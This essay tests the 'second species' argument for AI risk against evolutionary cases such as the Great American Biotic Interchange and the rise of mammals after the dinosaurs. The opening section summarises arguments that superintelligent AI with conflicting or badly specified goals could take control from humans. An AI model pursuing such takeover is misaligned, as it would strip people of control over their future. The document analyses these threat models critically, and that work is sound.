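# Evolutionary replacements before and beside humans: what they show about the fate of incumbents

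## Why is the rise of humans treated as the only precedent, and what would count as another?

Over the history of life, groups of organisms have often come to live where another group had lived, or in the same way. Mammals now fill most of the large-animal roles on land that dinosaurs once filled, and rats have spread across islands that previously had none. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence focus on one such episode, the rise of humans, because it seems to show what happens when a far more capable kind of agent appears among less capable ones.

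Three terms help compare the rise of humans with other cases. The *incumbent* is the species or group that holds a region or way of life at the start. The *newcomer* arrives or evolves later and could take over that region or way of life. A *replacement* has happened if the newcomer ends up holding it in the incumbent's place, whatever the cause.

### The argument from human dominance

The best-known version of the argument is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom argues that humans owe their dominant position to abilities that other animals' brains lack, since plenty of animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. If machines came to surpass human brains in general intelligence, they could become very powerful, and the fate of humans would depend on them. Bostrom adds that humans have one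 advantage gorillas lacked, since they get to make the first move and so have some say in what the machines will be like.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell called this the "gorilla problem" in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He defined it as the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines, a definition quoted in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) reduces the argument to three steps: intelligence gives humans power over the world and over other species; humans will build systems with superhuman intelligence; so humans face the problem of keeping power, forever, over things more powerful than themselves. Russell presents this as the puzzle behind Alan Turing's remark to a Manchester audience in 1951 that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control.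 He also gives a reason for conflict that the gorilla comparison leaves out. In his account, machines can come into conflict with humans even if they have no wishes of their own, because people gave them fixed objectives and specified those objectives badly.

Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, splits what he calls the "second species" argument into four claims. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks as people do.) He argues that, without a concerted effort at prevention, there is a significant chance that people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans, that these will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, that the goals will conflict with human ones, and that such AIs would gain control of humanity's future. Evolution bears mainly on the last claim. The fate of the gorillas doesn't show whether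 engineers will build such machines, and it shows little about what goals the machines will have. Taking each claim as conditional on the ones before it, Ngo is most confident in the claim about superior intelligence and least confident in the claim about autonomous agents. He also warns that humans succeeded through a relentless drive to survive as well as intelligence, and he thinks any forecast about AI has to account for what would motivate it.

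AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, lays the argument out as a numbered list, which makes its weak joint easy to find. Humans dominate other animals mainly because of superior cognitive abilities. Therefore, if another "species" with still better abilities appears, people will no longer decide how the future goes, and most of what could have made it worth having will be gone. AI will be that species. The "therefore" carries most of the load here. The premise describes one newcomer, while the conclusion depends on a rule about newcomers in general. (Whether intelligence explains dominance even in animals is a further dispute: AI Impacts notes that elephants are much cleverer than moths and do not obviously dominate them.)

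The rise of humans is treated as the only precedent mostly because the argument is about *general* intelligence, and humans are the only species that clearly has it to a high degree. Ngo calls humans "the best example we currently have". Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried to collect comparable past events and conceded that the set of strikingly intelligent species might include only humans, or at most the great apes and other primates as well.

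### Reference classes and base rates

Forecasters commonly estimate how likely an outcome is by gathering similar past events, called the *reference class*, and finding how often the outcome occurred among them, called the *base rate*. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the example of car insurance. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, such as those in the same city, and can narrow the class by age or type of car.

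People also call this the outside view, as opposed to the inside view, which reasons from the details of the case. The outside view can do surprisingly well. LessWrong's *Inside/Outside View* recounts a study of Japanese students who expected, on average, to finish their essays ten days before the deadline. They finished one day before it, which is also when they said they had finished similar work in the past.

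Those students had many earlier essays to go by, but the method barely works with only one earlier case. Let *p* be the share of cases in which a much more capable newcomer takes control away from the incumbents. The chance of a takeover in a single case is just *p*. The human record is therefore nine times as likely if takeovers nearly always happen (*p* = 0.9) as if they seldom do (*p* = 0.1). That is some evidence, but it rules out very little. The usual 95% confidence interval for one success in one trial runs from 2.5% to 100%. Ten takeovers in ten independent cases would raise the lower end to about 69%.

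Even nine to one is too generous, because it wrongly assumes that somebody picked the case without knowing how it ended. People think of the rise of humans because humans took over and because they are human themselves. If a case comes to mind only when the newcomer wins, the case on record will be a win for any *p* above zero, so it provides no information about *p*.

Humans have met thousands of species, but the newcomer was human each time, so these encounters cannot show how often newcomers of that sort succeed. They do show how differently incumbents can fare under the same newcomer. Many large mammals vanished after people arrived, gorillas survive precariously, and house mice thrive in people's homes.

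### Reference-class tennis

More examples of newcomers would help, but someone would have to decide which ones are similar enough to count. Manheim (2020), in *Multitudinous outside views*, makes this point about base rates in general. A base rate is the rate of similar events, so a forecaster needs some idea of similarity before counting anything. When two people have different ideas of similarity, they end up in what Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, called "reference-class tennis". In LessWrong's example, one player treats the Internet as an event like the invention of agriculture, while the other treats it as a recent communications technology and forecasts from television. Each feels that the right class is obvious, and neither has any argument left that would persuade the other.

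The choice of reference class also affects how dangerous AI looks. Someone worried about AI can class it with "more intelligent species" and cite the gorillas, while someone unworried can class it with "inventions that people feared", none of which has killed everybody so far. Estimates vary widely even within the first class. Freitas-Groff takes half of the megafauna (very large animal) species to have died out soon after humans arrived. Averaged over the eight living great ape species, of which only humans have caused extinctions as far as he knows, the figure drops to about 6%, and averaged over some 450 primate species it drops to about 0.1%.

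Yudkowsky thought the lack of comparable cases ruled out any outside view of AI. Writing to the economist Robin Hanson in October 2005 (*Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*), he reserved the term for situations where one can look up what happened the last dozen times someone tried much the same thing. Without such a record, he argued, people recall whichever analogies suit their thesis and present them as statistics. A comment under his later essay *Outside View as Conversation-Halter* makes the same criticism, using contact between humans and aliens as an example. One could point to a trend of more peaceful contact as technology advances and extrapolate to extremely peaceful aliens.

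Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction from AI has no reference class because it is unlike any past event, though they grant that uniqueness is a matter of degree. They note that people have tried animal extinctions, among other reference classes, but argue that these provide no evidence about whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

They are plainly right about whether anyone will develop it, because what happened to other species has no bearing on the progress of engineering. They are less clearly right about loss of control, because the argument from human dominance itself rests on an animal case. Someone who cites the gorillas has already accepted the biological record as some evidence, and can hardly object when other people look at the rest of it. Freitas-Groff similarly argues that most arguments for AI risk are about intelligence in general, so they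 imply predictions about other intelligent species, and those predictions can be wrong.

There is also practical advice for people arguing over which reference class to use. In an interview excerpted in *Reference class forecasting* (2023), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman said he thought the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg would recommend picking several classes and comparing their statistics. If the statistics agree, the estimate is probably about right, and if they don't, it needs more thought. Freitas-Groff defends his own exercise on similar grounds. He argues that some classes are more plausible than others, and that a range of answers at least shows which class someone has to rely on to reach a high or low number. In his results, concern about AI rises with the weight given to what humans did to other animals. The historical record probably can't support more than this kind of comparison.

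### What would count as another case

To escape the selection problem, a case has to qualify by how it began, whatever its ending. It needs an incumbent, a newcomer that could have taken over the incumbent's region or way of life, and some ability in which the newcomer was better. Newcomers that got nowhere belong in the sample just as much as those that swept a continent. (In practice they are harder to find, since a failed newcomer leaves few fossils and attracts few papers.)

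This condition does not require general intelligence. Freitas-Groff also drops that requirement when he includes invasive mammals, which need not be smarter than the animals they meet but bring abilities new to the ecosystem. Allowing any ability makes the sample much larger than one, but most of the cases in it will resemble a machine that plans much less than humans do.

A replacement alone is also weak evidence of what a newcomer can do to an incumbent. In an invented example, a lake holds a species of fish that lives on snails. A second species with stronger jaws gets in through a flooded channel, and a century later only the second species is left. The newcomers may have cracked snails so quickly that the older fish starved. That would be *competitive displacement*, in which the newcomer causes the incumbent's decline by taking resources it needs. Or a hard winter may have killed the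 older fish, and the newcomers spread through an empty lake. That would be *opportunistic replacement*, in which something else removes the incumbent and the newcomer fills the gap. In the second case, the strong-jawed fish might have lived in a corner of the lake for ages, unable to spread while the older species was eating the snails.

Someone who surveyed the lake only at the beginning and the end could not tell these stories apart. Dates would help, because if the older fish were already dying before the channel flooded, the newcomers did not start the decline. They could still have finished it by keeping a weakened population from recovering.

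Newcomers can also harm incumbents without competing with them, by eating them, infecting them or altering their surroundings. Freitas-Groff treats disease, predation and over-harvesting all as cases of a species expanding without regard to its neighbours. Grouping them may be fair for a rough estimate, but it is too coarse for judging whether the incumbents could have survived, because surviving a predator takes different defences from surviving a food shortage.

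### Four questions for each case

Any candidate can face the same questions:

1. Was the newcomer more capable than the incumbent, and at what?
2. Did the newcomer cause the incumbent's loss?
3. Was the incumbent extinguished, reduced, left alone or absorbed?
4. How long did it take?

The gorilla case is less tidy than the argument suggests. Humans are better at planning, making tools and passing on what they learn, but much worse at living on leaves. Humans did cause the gorillas' losses, but gorillas survive, though The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a profile of Bostrom, puts them at the edge of annihilation. How long the replacement took depends on the starting point. Project Syndicate's *Which AI Risks Matter?* dates the split between the two lineages to around ten million years ago, and for nearly all of that period no human ancestor threatened to wipe out the gorillas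 in a forest. Freitas-Groff assumes that a superhuman AI would act faster than humans did and rescales his biological timespans to allow for it, so durations from the fossil record do not carry over directly to machines.

The question about outcomes needs four possible answers because extinction and loss of control are different events. Extinction means that no member of the species survives. Control is harder to define, but we can use Russell's account of power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. A group can lose control and still survive. Russell describes one such future for humans, in which machines gradually take over running civilisation and people become too weak to take it back.

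Treating extinction and loss of control as the same outcome distorts the argument. If only extinctions count, the gorillas become a case in which the incumbent survived, although Bostrom chose them to illustrate dependence. If every loss of control counts as a catastrophe on the scale of extinction, the human record looks deadlier than it was. Freitas-Groff tallies extinction separately from the share of resources that the newcomer captures, and his results for the two differ greatly. His average estimates run from about 0.03% to 4% for human extinction by 2070, and from about 16% to 26% for AI control of the resources humans now hold. He notes that neither tally matches "existential risk", the usual term for the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Extinction is narrower because it omits permanent disempowerment, while takeover is broader because a newcomer in control could in theory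 leave the incumbents better off.

For animals, a share of land or food has to serve as a proxy for control, but it is an imperfect one, as is population size. Cattle far outnumber gorillas, but people decide where cattle live, whether they breed and when they die.

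## What happened to South America's mammals when the Americas joined?

About three million years ago the Isthmus of Panama joined North and South America, and land mammals spread across it in both directions, an event called the Great American Biotic Interchange. It is an unusually good case for comparing newcomers with incumbents, because each continent's mammals were incumbents at home and newcomers abroad. Northern mammals did much better in the south than southern mammals did in the north. For a long time the usual explanation was that northern mammals were stronger competitors, which some writers attributed to their larger brains.

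### Isolation, early crossings and the land bridge

South America lost its last link with another continent about 30 million years ago, when the sea opened between it and Antarctica, according to *Influence of continental history on the ecological specialization and macroevolutionary processes*. Many of its mammals lived nowhere else. The plant-eaters included sloths, the armoured glyptodonts and several orders of hoofed animals with no living descendants, such as the notoungulates and litopterns. The main mammalian predators were the sparassodonts, close relatives of the marsupials. Flightless "terror birds" and land-living relatives of crocodiles also hunted there. A few groups of mammals had arrived from Africa. *Neotropical mammal diversity and the Great American Biotic Interchange* (Carrillo, Forasiepi and colleagues, 2015) dates the arrival of the rodent group that includes capybaras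 and chinchillas to about 41 million years ago, and that of monkeys to about 26 million.

Mammals began crossing between the Americas well before a complete land bridge formed. Ground sloths reached North America about 9 million years ago, according to *In the Wake of Invasion*, and a procyonid (a member of the raccoon family) reached South America about 7.3 million years ago. Some fossils from the Amazon basin, including tapirs, peccaries and elephant-like gomphotheres, would put the first northern arrivals at about 10 million years ago, but other palaeontologists dispute their ages and identifications. Rivers there build young terraces out of old sediment, so bones of very different ages can end up side by side.

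*The Great American Biotic Interchange revisited* (Domingo, Tomassini and colleagues, 2020) dates the completion of the land bridge to 3.1 to 2.7 million years ago. Animals then crossed in pulses, probably because sea level and climate kept changing as ice sheets grew and shrank. According to *Dispersal of Pleistocene Equus (Family Equidae) into South America*, the palaeontologist Woodburne distinguished four pulses, at 2.6 to 2.4 million, about 1.8 million, 1.0 to 0.8 million and about 125,000 years ago. Researchers are still revising the dates of particular arrivals. Woodburne placed the arrival of horses of the modern genus in the last pulse, but fossils from Tarija in Bolivia suggest that they came in the third.

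Similar numbers of northern and southern mammal families took part in the exchange until the early Pliocene, an epoch that ran from 5.3 to 2.6 million years ago. The imbalance appeared in the next epoch, the Pleistocene, and remains today. *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals drove the asymmetry* (Carrillo, Faurby and colleagues, 2020) reports that 45% of the mammal genera now living in South America descend from northern immigrants. In North America only 10% descend from southern immigrants, though the figure rises to 37% if Central America is counted as part of the north.

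### Four explanations and 20,000 fossils

Carrillo's team tested four explanations, more than one of which could be true:

1. Northern mammals crossed at a higher rate than southern ones.
2. Both sides crossed at similar rates, but the northerners split into more new genera after they arrived.
3. Southern natives died out faster, which left fewer of them to share the continent or to go north.
4. Both sides crossed at similar rates, but the north had more genera to send.

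The team used 19,878 fossil finds, 16,859 from North America and 3,019 from South America, and assigned each genus to the continent where its order or family first appeared. A simple count would mislead because the northern record is much fuller. For the Pleistocene, the team estimated that a northern genus yields 3.75 times as many finds per million years as a southern one. Their Bayesian models therefore estimate this sampling rate together with the rates of dispersal, origination (the appearance of new genera) and extinction, so that sparse sampling is not mistaken for low diversity. To allow for uncertain dates, they repeated the analysis 100 times, each time drawing every fossil's age at random from its possible range. They left out roughly the last 126,000 years because the loss of giant sloths and other large mammals after humans arrived would have distorted the rates.

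The first explanation, that mammals dispersed south at a higher rate than north, failed. In the Pleistocene the estimated rate was 0.65 per genus per million years southward and 0.60 northward, and the uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely. The second, that immigrants diversified faster in the south, had been the prevailing view. Carrillo and colleagues reject it because they found no significant difference between the continents, but this evidence is weaker than "reject" suggests, because the ranges are wide enough that they could hide a real difference. Their mean estimate for the Pliocene is 0.65 new genera per immigrant genus per million years in the south (range 0.23 to 1.12) and 0.30 in the north (range 0 to 0.72).

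Extinction among the natives gave a clearer result. These are the team's estimates of extinctions per native genus per million years, with 95% credible intervals:

| Period | North America | South America |
|---|---|---|
| Late Miocene (11.6–5.3 million years ago) | 0.08 (0.06–0.11) | 0.17 (0.13–0.21) |
| Pliocene (5.3–2.6 million years ago) | 0.18 (0.13–0.23) | 0.32 (0.24–0.40) |
| Early and middle Pleistocene (2.6–0.126 million years ago) | 0.19 (0.15–0.24) | 0.18 (0.12–0.26) |

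Between the late Miocene and the Pliocene, the number of native genera fell by 52% in South America and by 25% in North America. By the Pleistocene, the south had half as many native genera as the north. Extinction in the south had therefore left fewer native genera that could spread north.

Extinction alone can make an exchange uneven, as a made-up example shows. Suppose each continent has 100 native genera, all equally good competitors, and 30% of them spread to the other continent while also surviving at home. Newcomers then make up 30 of 130 genera on each continent, or 23%. Now suppose half the southern genera die out before anything crosses. The south receives 30 northern genera and has 50 surviving natives, so newcomers make up 38% of its genera. The north receives 15 southern genera and has 100 natives, so newcomers make up 13%.

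The team's raw Pleistocene counts follow a similar pattern. In the orders large enough for them to tabulate, South America had 62 immigrant genera, equal to 32% of North America's 194 native genera. North America had 19 immigrant genera, equal to 29% of South America's 65 native genera. The match is only rough because these counts are uncorrected for sampling and include genera that evolved after their ancestors crossed.

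Some northern mammals did better in the south than others. Even-toed hoofed animals (the deer and camel order) and Carnivora (the order of cats, dogs, bears and raccoons) each had 21 genera there, more than a random draw from the northern fauna would give. Northern rodents had 12, fewer than expected from the 71 genera in the north. The team suspects it undercounted them, because these rodents are now most diverse in the Andes, where few good fossil sites have been found.

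### What killed the southern natives?

Carrillo and colleagues leave the cause of the extinctions open. Most of their Pliocene fossils come from the far south, especially the Argentine Pampas, where 37% of genera and 53% of species disappeared around 3.3 million years ago. These losses appear just above a rock layer that records a meteorite impact, and the region was becoming cooler and drier at about that time. In an interview with Azar (*QnAs with Juan Carrillo*), Carrillo named two other possible causes, more effective predators from the north and diseases that early immigrants may have carried, and said a combination was likely. He called the view that southern mammals were simply less competitive oversimplified.

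The extinction rates count against competition from northern immigrants as the main cause. If the immigrants were driving out the natives, native extinctions should have peaked when immigrants were most numerous, but most of the losses seem to have come earlier. The number of immigrant genera in South America rose fourfold in the Pleistocene, while the extinction rate among southern natives fell from 0.32 to 0.18, about the same as in the north.

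There are three objections to this conclusion. The periods in the analysis are millions of years long, so it can't separate any harm that early immigrants did late in the Pliocene from what came before. The first wave of losses may also have removed the most vulnerable genera and left hardier ones to face the main invasion. And a genus survives as long as one of its species does, so natives could have lost much of their range or numbers without changing the rates.

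### The sparassodonts and the northern carnivores

The predators provide a more direct test of the competition explanation. Sparassodonts, a group of predatory mammals, ranged from about 250 grams to more than 200 kilograms. Some resembled foxes, and one, *Thylacosmilus*, had long sabre teeth like the northern sabre-toothed cats. They were extinct by about three million years ago, and cats, dogs and weasels now live in their place.

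The dates rule out the simplest competition account, in which northern predators drove the sparassodonts out. Tarquini, Ladevèze and Prevosti (2022), in *The multicausal twilight of South American native mammalian predators (Metatheria, Sparassodonta)*, estimated speciation and extinction rates from the fossils of 66 sparassodont species. The extinction rate overtook the speciation rate about 17 million years ago, and the group never recovered. The first northern carnivores arrived only about 7 million years ago, and the sparassodonts' extinction rate did not rise when they came. They were omnivorous procyonids, which lived differently from the more strictly meat-eating sparassodonts. The likelier rivals (cats, dogs and weasels) appear only after the last sparassodonts had died out. On this evidence, the replacement was opportunistic.

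In 2013, Prevosti, Forasiepi and Zimicz argued that these predators were replaced without competition. In a 2015 survey, Carrillo and colleagues treated this as demonstrated, but noted that nobody had rigorously tested the competition claim for South American mammals in general.

Tarquini and colleagues also looked for statistical links between the sparassodonts' rise and decline and many other variables. They found none with the diversity of northern carnivores, terror birds or carnivorous opossums. Sparassodonts formed new species faster when rodents and litopterns were diverse and when carbon dioxide levels were high, and died out faster when litopterns and other marsupial relatives declined. In one version of the analysis, their decline also correlated with the rise of the Andes, which dried out much of the continent. But many of these links only just pass the model's threshold, and the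 team acknowledges that predators and prey may have suffered from the same change of climate. The order of events is much better evidence against competition than these correlations are for any other cause.

Even the order of events depends on a patchy fossil record. *Spatiotemporal variability in the South American mammalian fossil record* (Ugarte, Nascimento and Pires 2025) found that fossils come overwhelmingly from the southern lowlands. The dates when species in the older native groups appeared or disappeared were often uncertain by more than five million years, compared with typically less than two million for the later immigrants. Northern cats might have lived in the tropics for some time before they left any bones in Argentina, but they could explain a decline that began 17 million years ago only if they had been there undetected for a very long time.

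More recently, Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and Terribile (2024), in *No evidence for niche competition in the extinction*, examined whether the two kinds of sabre-tooth could have met at all. They matched fossil sites of *Thylacosmilus* and two species of the cat *Smilodon* to reconstructed temperature and rainfall, then used Schoener's *D* to measure how much the animals' climates overlapped, from 0 for no shared climate to 1 for identical climates. *Thylacosmilus* scored 0.34 with *Smilodon fatalis* and 0.10 with *Smilodon populator*. The first figure was higher than expected by chance, but *Thylacosmilus* is known only from Argentina, where nobody has found *S. fatalis*. The second was no higher than expected by chance, although *S. populator* was the more widespread of the two cats in South America.

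These numbers add little because they come from only 12 finds of *Thylacosmilus*, 10 of *S. fatalis* and 6 of *S. populator*, spread over two million years. Overlap in climate also doesn't show that they had similar diets, since two predators in the same climate may hunt quite different animals. The team suggests that *Thylacosmilus* tolerated a narrower range of climates than the cats and so was more vulnerable to change. But they measured that range as the gap between the highest and lowest values, which tends to be narrower when there are fewer finds, and they had 20 finds of *Thylacosmilus* compared with 70 and 66 of the two cats. They acknowledge that the shortage of records may have contributed to the narrower range.

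Carbon in fossil teeth provides some evidence about diet. Warm-climate grasses have a different mix of carbon isotopes from trees and most other plants, and the difference passes up the food chain. Domingo and colleagues analysed more than 400 samples from the Pampas and found that sparassodonts and northern carnivores took prey from different kinds of vegetation. However, the sparassodont teeth are older, and warm-climate grasses had spread in the meantime, so the two groups did not necessarily have different preferences.

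The same teeth show that southern rodents, notoungulates and ground sloths began eating the new grasses as these spread. This casts doubt on the idea that southern plant-eaters were unable to change their diets, though northern horses, camels and gomphotheres may have been helped to settle by their own flexible diets.

### Were southern animals easier prey?

The northern predators may have affected the southern plant-eaters more than they affected the southern predators. Faurby and Svenning (2016) argue in *The asymmetry in the Great American Biotic Interchange in mammals* that South America had lacked effective mammalian predators, so its mammals had evolved without defences against cats and dogs. On this view, the southern mammals could have fared badly even if they were good at finding food.

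Faurby and Svenning tested the idea by asking which southern groups colonised the north. If predators were the obstacle, the successful groups should have been hard to catch or kill. Groups of large or tree-living animals did do better, once the analysis allowed for shared ancestry. If large animals did better simply because they travel further, size should also have helped northern mammals going south, but success in that direction had no link with traits that protect against predators. The pattern among southern groups appears only when the data include species that died out at the end of the Pleistocene, because most of the mammals that had invaded the north died out then.

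The result is consistent with predation but doesn't prove it, since nobody can observe what killed the extinct groups. Predation also explains why few South American mammals got established in the north better than it explains why so many had already died out in South America. Cats, dogs and weasels arrived there too late to have caused the losses of the late Miocene or most of the Pliocene.

Predators could still have affected what happened afterwards. Carrillo and colleagues suggest that deer, camels and their relatives did well in the south because they had evolved alongside such predators, while the native hoofed animals had not. Alternatively, they suggest, the immigrants did well because they had left their diseases and other enemies behind.

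### How much did climate do?

Climate could have affected which animals crossed and which died out. In *Reviewing the Great American Biotic Interchange*, Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) compared the ages of 325 dispersal records from 87 published studies with oxygen isotopes, a standard indicator of past temperature. They conclude that crossings began about 23 million years ago, became continuous about 15 million years ago as the world cooled, and increased most steeply in the last few million years.

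The early start may be an artefact of how the team recorded dates. When a study gave only a geological period for a crossing, they entered both ends of that period, so a crossing dated only to the Miocene counted once at 23.03 million years ago and again at 5.33 million. The oldest dates in their data are exactly 23.03 million years ago. The link with cooling is also uncertain, because temperature fell while the land bridge was forming and the fossil record was improving, and a simple correlation can't separate the effects of the three.

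The palaeontologist David Webb suggested that cooling during glacial periods spread savanna through the tropics, which let open-country mammals pass. According to Carrillo and colleagues' 2015 survey, more recent evidence does not support a wide expansion of savanna there.

The evidence on extinction is just as unsettled. Researchers usually attribute the Pliocene losses in the Pampas to cooling and drying, and Tarquini and colleagues attribute part of the sparassodonts' decline to the same changes. But the 2025 review cites earlier work, by some of the same researchers, that tied mammal extinctions in South America to warm phases. Climate remains a plausible cause, and it fits the timing better than northern competitors do because it was already changing when the losses began. Nobody has yet shown which change caused the extinctions, or how.

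### Southerners in the north, and animals other than mammals

Some South American mammals did very well in North America. Nine genera from the order of sloths and anteaters lived there during the Pleistocene, when South America had 16. North America also had five genera of armadillos and their armoured relatives, four from the capybara's group of rodents, and the notoungulate *Mixotoxodon*. Armadillos, porcupines and opossums still live in North America, but the giant forms are extinct, so a count of living genera understates the southern invasion. Faurby and Svenning think human hunters probably caused those extinctions.

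The imbalance may also be limited to mammals. In the 2025 review, birds, reptiles, plants and invertebrates showed no clear tendency to move in one direction more than the other. Only the birds, with 55 records, provide much evidence, since the review had nine records for invertebrates, five for plants and three for reptiles. Amphibians appeared to move mainly north, but this is based on a single family. Direction of travel is also a poor guide to which groups prospered, because northern and southern mammals crossed at similar rates but ended up with very different shares of each continent.

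Studies that reconstruct crossings from the DNA of living species suggest that more animals went north than south. Carrillo and colleagues cite one study of land animals generally, in which northward dispersal was about 30% higher after roughly 6 million years ago, and another in which birds moved mostly north. They think these results conflict with the fossils because DNA studies mostly capture movement through the tropics, while the fossils come mostly from temperate regions. In Panama, at the southern tip of North America, 5% of early Miocene mammals had southern origins, compared with 57% today.

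## Why did mammals not take over until the dinosaurs died?

Cats and dogs reached South America only after the native predators they replaced had died out. Mammals and dinosaurs, by contrast, lived side by side for well over 100 million years, about the first two thirds of the history of mammals, and mammals stayed mostly small. Then, 66 million years ago, an asteroid hit what is now the Yucatán peninsula, and every dinosaur lineage except the birds died out. Within a few million years mammals had spread into ways of life that were new to them. Dinosaurs had probably been keeping large mammals out, but that explanation fits small mammals poorly.

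### Why an occupied niche is hard to enter

A *niche* is the set of resources and conditions that a species needs and uses. Species already in a niche have an advantage over newcomers, which biologists call the *incumbency effect*. Incumbents are numerous and widespread, while newcomers start out so rare that one bad season can wipe them out. Newcomers are also poorly suited to the niche at first, because their ancestors evolved for a different one.

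A small insect-eating mammal living among plant-eating dinosaurs might have distant descendants that were excellent large browsers, but natural selection doesn't favor traits for their future usefulness, and every generation on the way has to survive. The first ones to live partly on leaves would have an insect-eater's teeth and gut, and far better browsers would already have picked over the plants. They would leave fewer young than their relatives that ate only insects, so the lineage would stay insect-eating. Without the dinosaurs, even a bad browser could survive, and its descendants would have time to improve. Incumbents therefore keep out newcomers that compete poorly at the start, however good those newcomers might eventually become.

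A better-equipped group can still gain ground without driving out its rivals. Rosenzweig and McCord (1991), in *Incumbent replacement*, proposed that it does so by filling vacancies. Species die out all the time for reasons unrelated to rivals, and when a species of the old group disappears, a new species from either group can evolve to take its place. The newer group fills the vacancy more often if it has what they call a key adaptation, a trait that improves at least one function while impairing the others less than before. On this account, replacement can go no faster than the old species die out, which would explain why so many replacements seem to cluster around mass extinctions.

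Their example is turtles. Turtles that could bend their necks, and so protect their heads inside their shells, replaced straight-necked turtles four or five times in different parts of the world. The successful turtles bent their necks into an S-curve in the north and sideways on the southern continents. The replacement happened in Eurasia as early as the Cretaceous, which ended with the asteroid impact, and in mainland Australia as late as the Pleistocene, more than 60 million years after the impact. It took millions of years everywhere, though in North America much of it happened in a burst during and just after a mass extinction.

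Turtles that could bend their necks, in one of two different ways, replaced straight-necked turtles four or five times, which makes luck an unlikely explanation. The repetition is weaker evidence of how the straight-necked turtles died out. Slow competitive displacement could leave a similar record if harsh conditions sped it up. Rosenzweig and McCord also picked a case in which the newcomers had won.

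Incumbent replacement complicates the distinction between competitive displacement and opportunistic replacement. It is opportunistic because something other than the newcomer removes the old species, but which species takes over still depends on ability. Evidence that a newcomer didn't cause the incumbents' extinction therefore doesn't show that its abilities were irrelevant.

### A model of vacancies

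An invented model shows how slow the process can be. Suppose that an old group holds every niche in a region at the start. Each niche falls vacant at a rate *m*, for reasons unrelated to the newcomers. Whenever one does, the newcomers win it with probability *p*, and otherwise the old group refills it. After time *t*, a share e^(−*mt*) of the niches has never fallen vacant and still belongs to the old group. The newcomers hold a fraction *p* of the rest, so their share of all niches is

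*p*(1 − e^(−*mt*)).

Let *m* be 0.02 per million years, so that each niche falls vacant about once in 50 million years, and let *p* be 0.6, so that the newcomers are somewhat better at filling gaps. After 50 million years they hold about 38% of the niches. A catastrophe at the start that emptied 75% of the niches would give them 45% as soon as the gaps filled. Ordinary turnover would need about 69 million years to give them the same share, and in both cases they would take only niches that were already vacant.

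The weakest assumption is that *p* stays the same. After an ordinary extinction, the most likely replacement is a close relative of the lost species that already lives in a similar way, so outsiders may have almost no chance. A catastrophe that kills the whole group kills those relatives too. Suppose that *p* is 0.02 before the catastrophe and 1 after it. The newcomers would hold just over 1% of the niches after 50 million years of ordinary extinctions, then take every niche the catastrophe emptied. For large land animals, the end of the Cretaceous looks more like this version, in which *p* rises.

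### Mammals before and after the impact

The mammals of the dinosaurs' time included burrowers, climbers, swimmers, gliders and hunters. But most weighed less than a kilogram and the largest about 14, according to Brocklehurst, Panciroli and colleagues (2021), in *Mammaliaform extinctions as a driver of the morphological radiation of Cenozoic mammals*. In their data, the eutherians, the branch that includes all placental mammals, had no species above 5 kilograms until after the extinction. The smallest known adult dinosaur, excluding birds, weighed about 400 grams. Most mammals were smaller than that, as one would expect if dinosaurs held the niches for larger animals.

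Late in the Cretaceous, several groups of mammals were already evolving a wider range of body sizes, along with teeth for grinding plants. Some palaeontologists therefore date the rise of modern mammals, perhaps helped by the spread of flowering plants, to before the asteroid. Brocklehurst and colleagues accept that this expansion happened but consider it small compared with later ones. They argue that much of it only made up for variety lost when older kinds of mammal died out in the middle of the Cretaceous.

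The increase after the impact was much larger. Close and Reijenga (2025), in *Tetrapod species–area relationships across the Cretaceous–Paleogene mass extinction*, used 14,887 fossil finds to estimate how many species of land vertebrates lived in North America over about 36 million years, roughly half before the extinction and half after. They left out flying animals, whose fossils are too scarce. Within areas roughly 100 kilometres across, the number of mammal species nearly doubled between the last stage of the Cretaceous and the first stage after it. By the early Eocene, some ten million years after the impact, it had quadrupled.

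Lizards, crocodilians, turtles and amphibians also survived, and in principle the same niches were open to them. Close and Reijenga found that none of these groups rebounded as mammals did. These groups have sparser fossil records, and the comparison leaves out birds, which also diversified quickly. Still, the difference suggests that mammals were better than most survivors at filling the niches the asteroid had emptied, which in the model's terms means they had a high *p*.

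*Persistent body size bias in the fossil record* concludes that the fossil record of North American mammals since the extinction is missing many small species, because palaeontologists have sampled large ones more completely. The size of the typical mammal may therefore have increased less than the fossils suggest. But the bias can't explain the arrival of large mammals, since large bones are the least likely to be missing.

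### Were other mammals in the way?

Brocklehurst and colleagues measured how much new anatomy mammals were evolving, and did not find the pattern expected if dinosaurs had been the only obstacle. In that case, the dinosaurs' disappearance should soon have freed mammals, starting with the larger ones.

The team used large tables of skeletal traits to compare species in pairs. They estimated how many evolutionary changes separated each pair on the family tree and how different the two skeletons were. The difference grows with the number of changes at first, then levels off because lineages keep arriving at forms that others have already reached. The level it reaches measures how wide a range of forms was open to the group. A low level means that the group's own biology or its surroundings restricted that range. To judge what counts as low, the team simulated evolution on the same tree with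 every kind of change equally likely.

Eutherians give the clearest sequence:

| Eutherian mammals | Levelling-off point | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Before the extinction | 0.72 | 0.77–0.83 |
| Early Paleocene (66–61.6 million years ago) | 0.74 | 0.76–0.81 |
| Late Paleocene | 0.85 | 0.82–0.90 |
| Eocene to recent | 0.84 | 0.81–0.85 |
| Under 100 grams, before the extinction | 0.62 | 0.81–0.89 |
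| Under 100 grams, Paleogene (after the extinction) | 0.87 | 0.83–0.98 |

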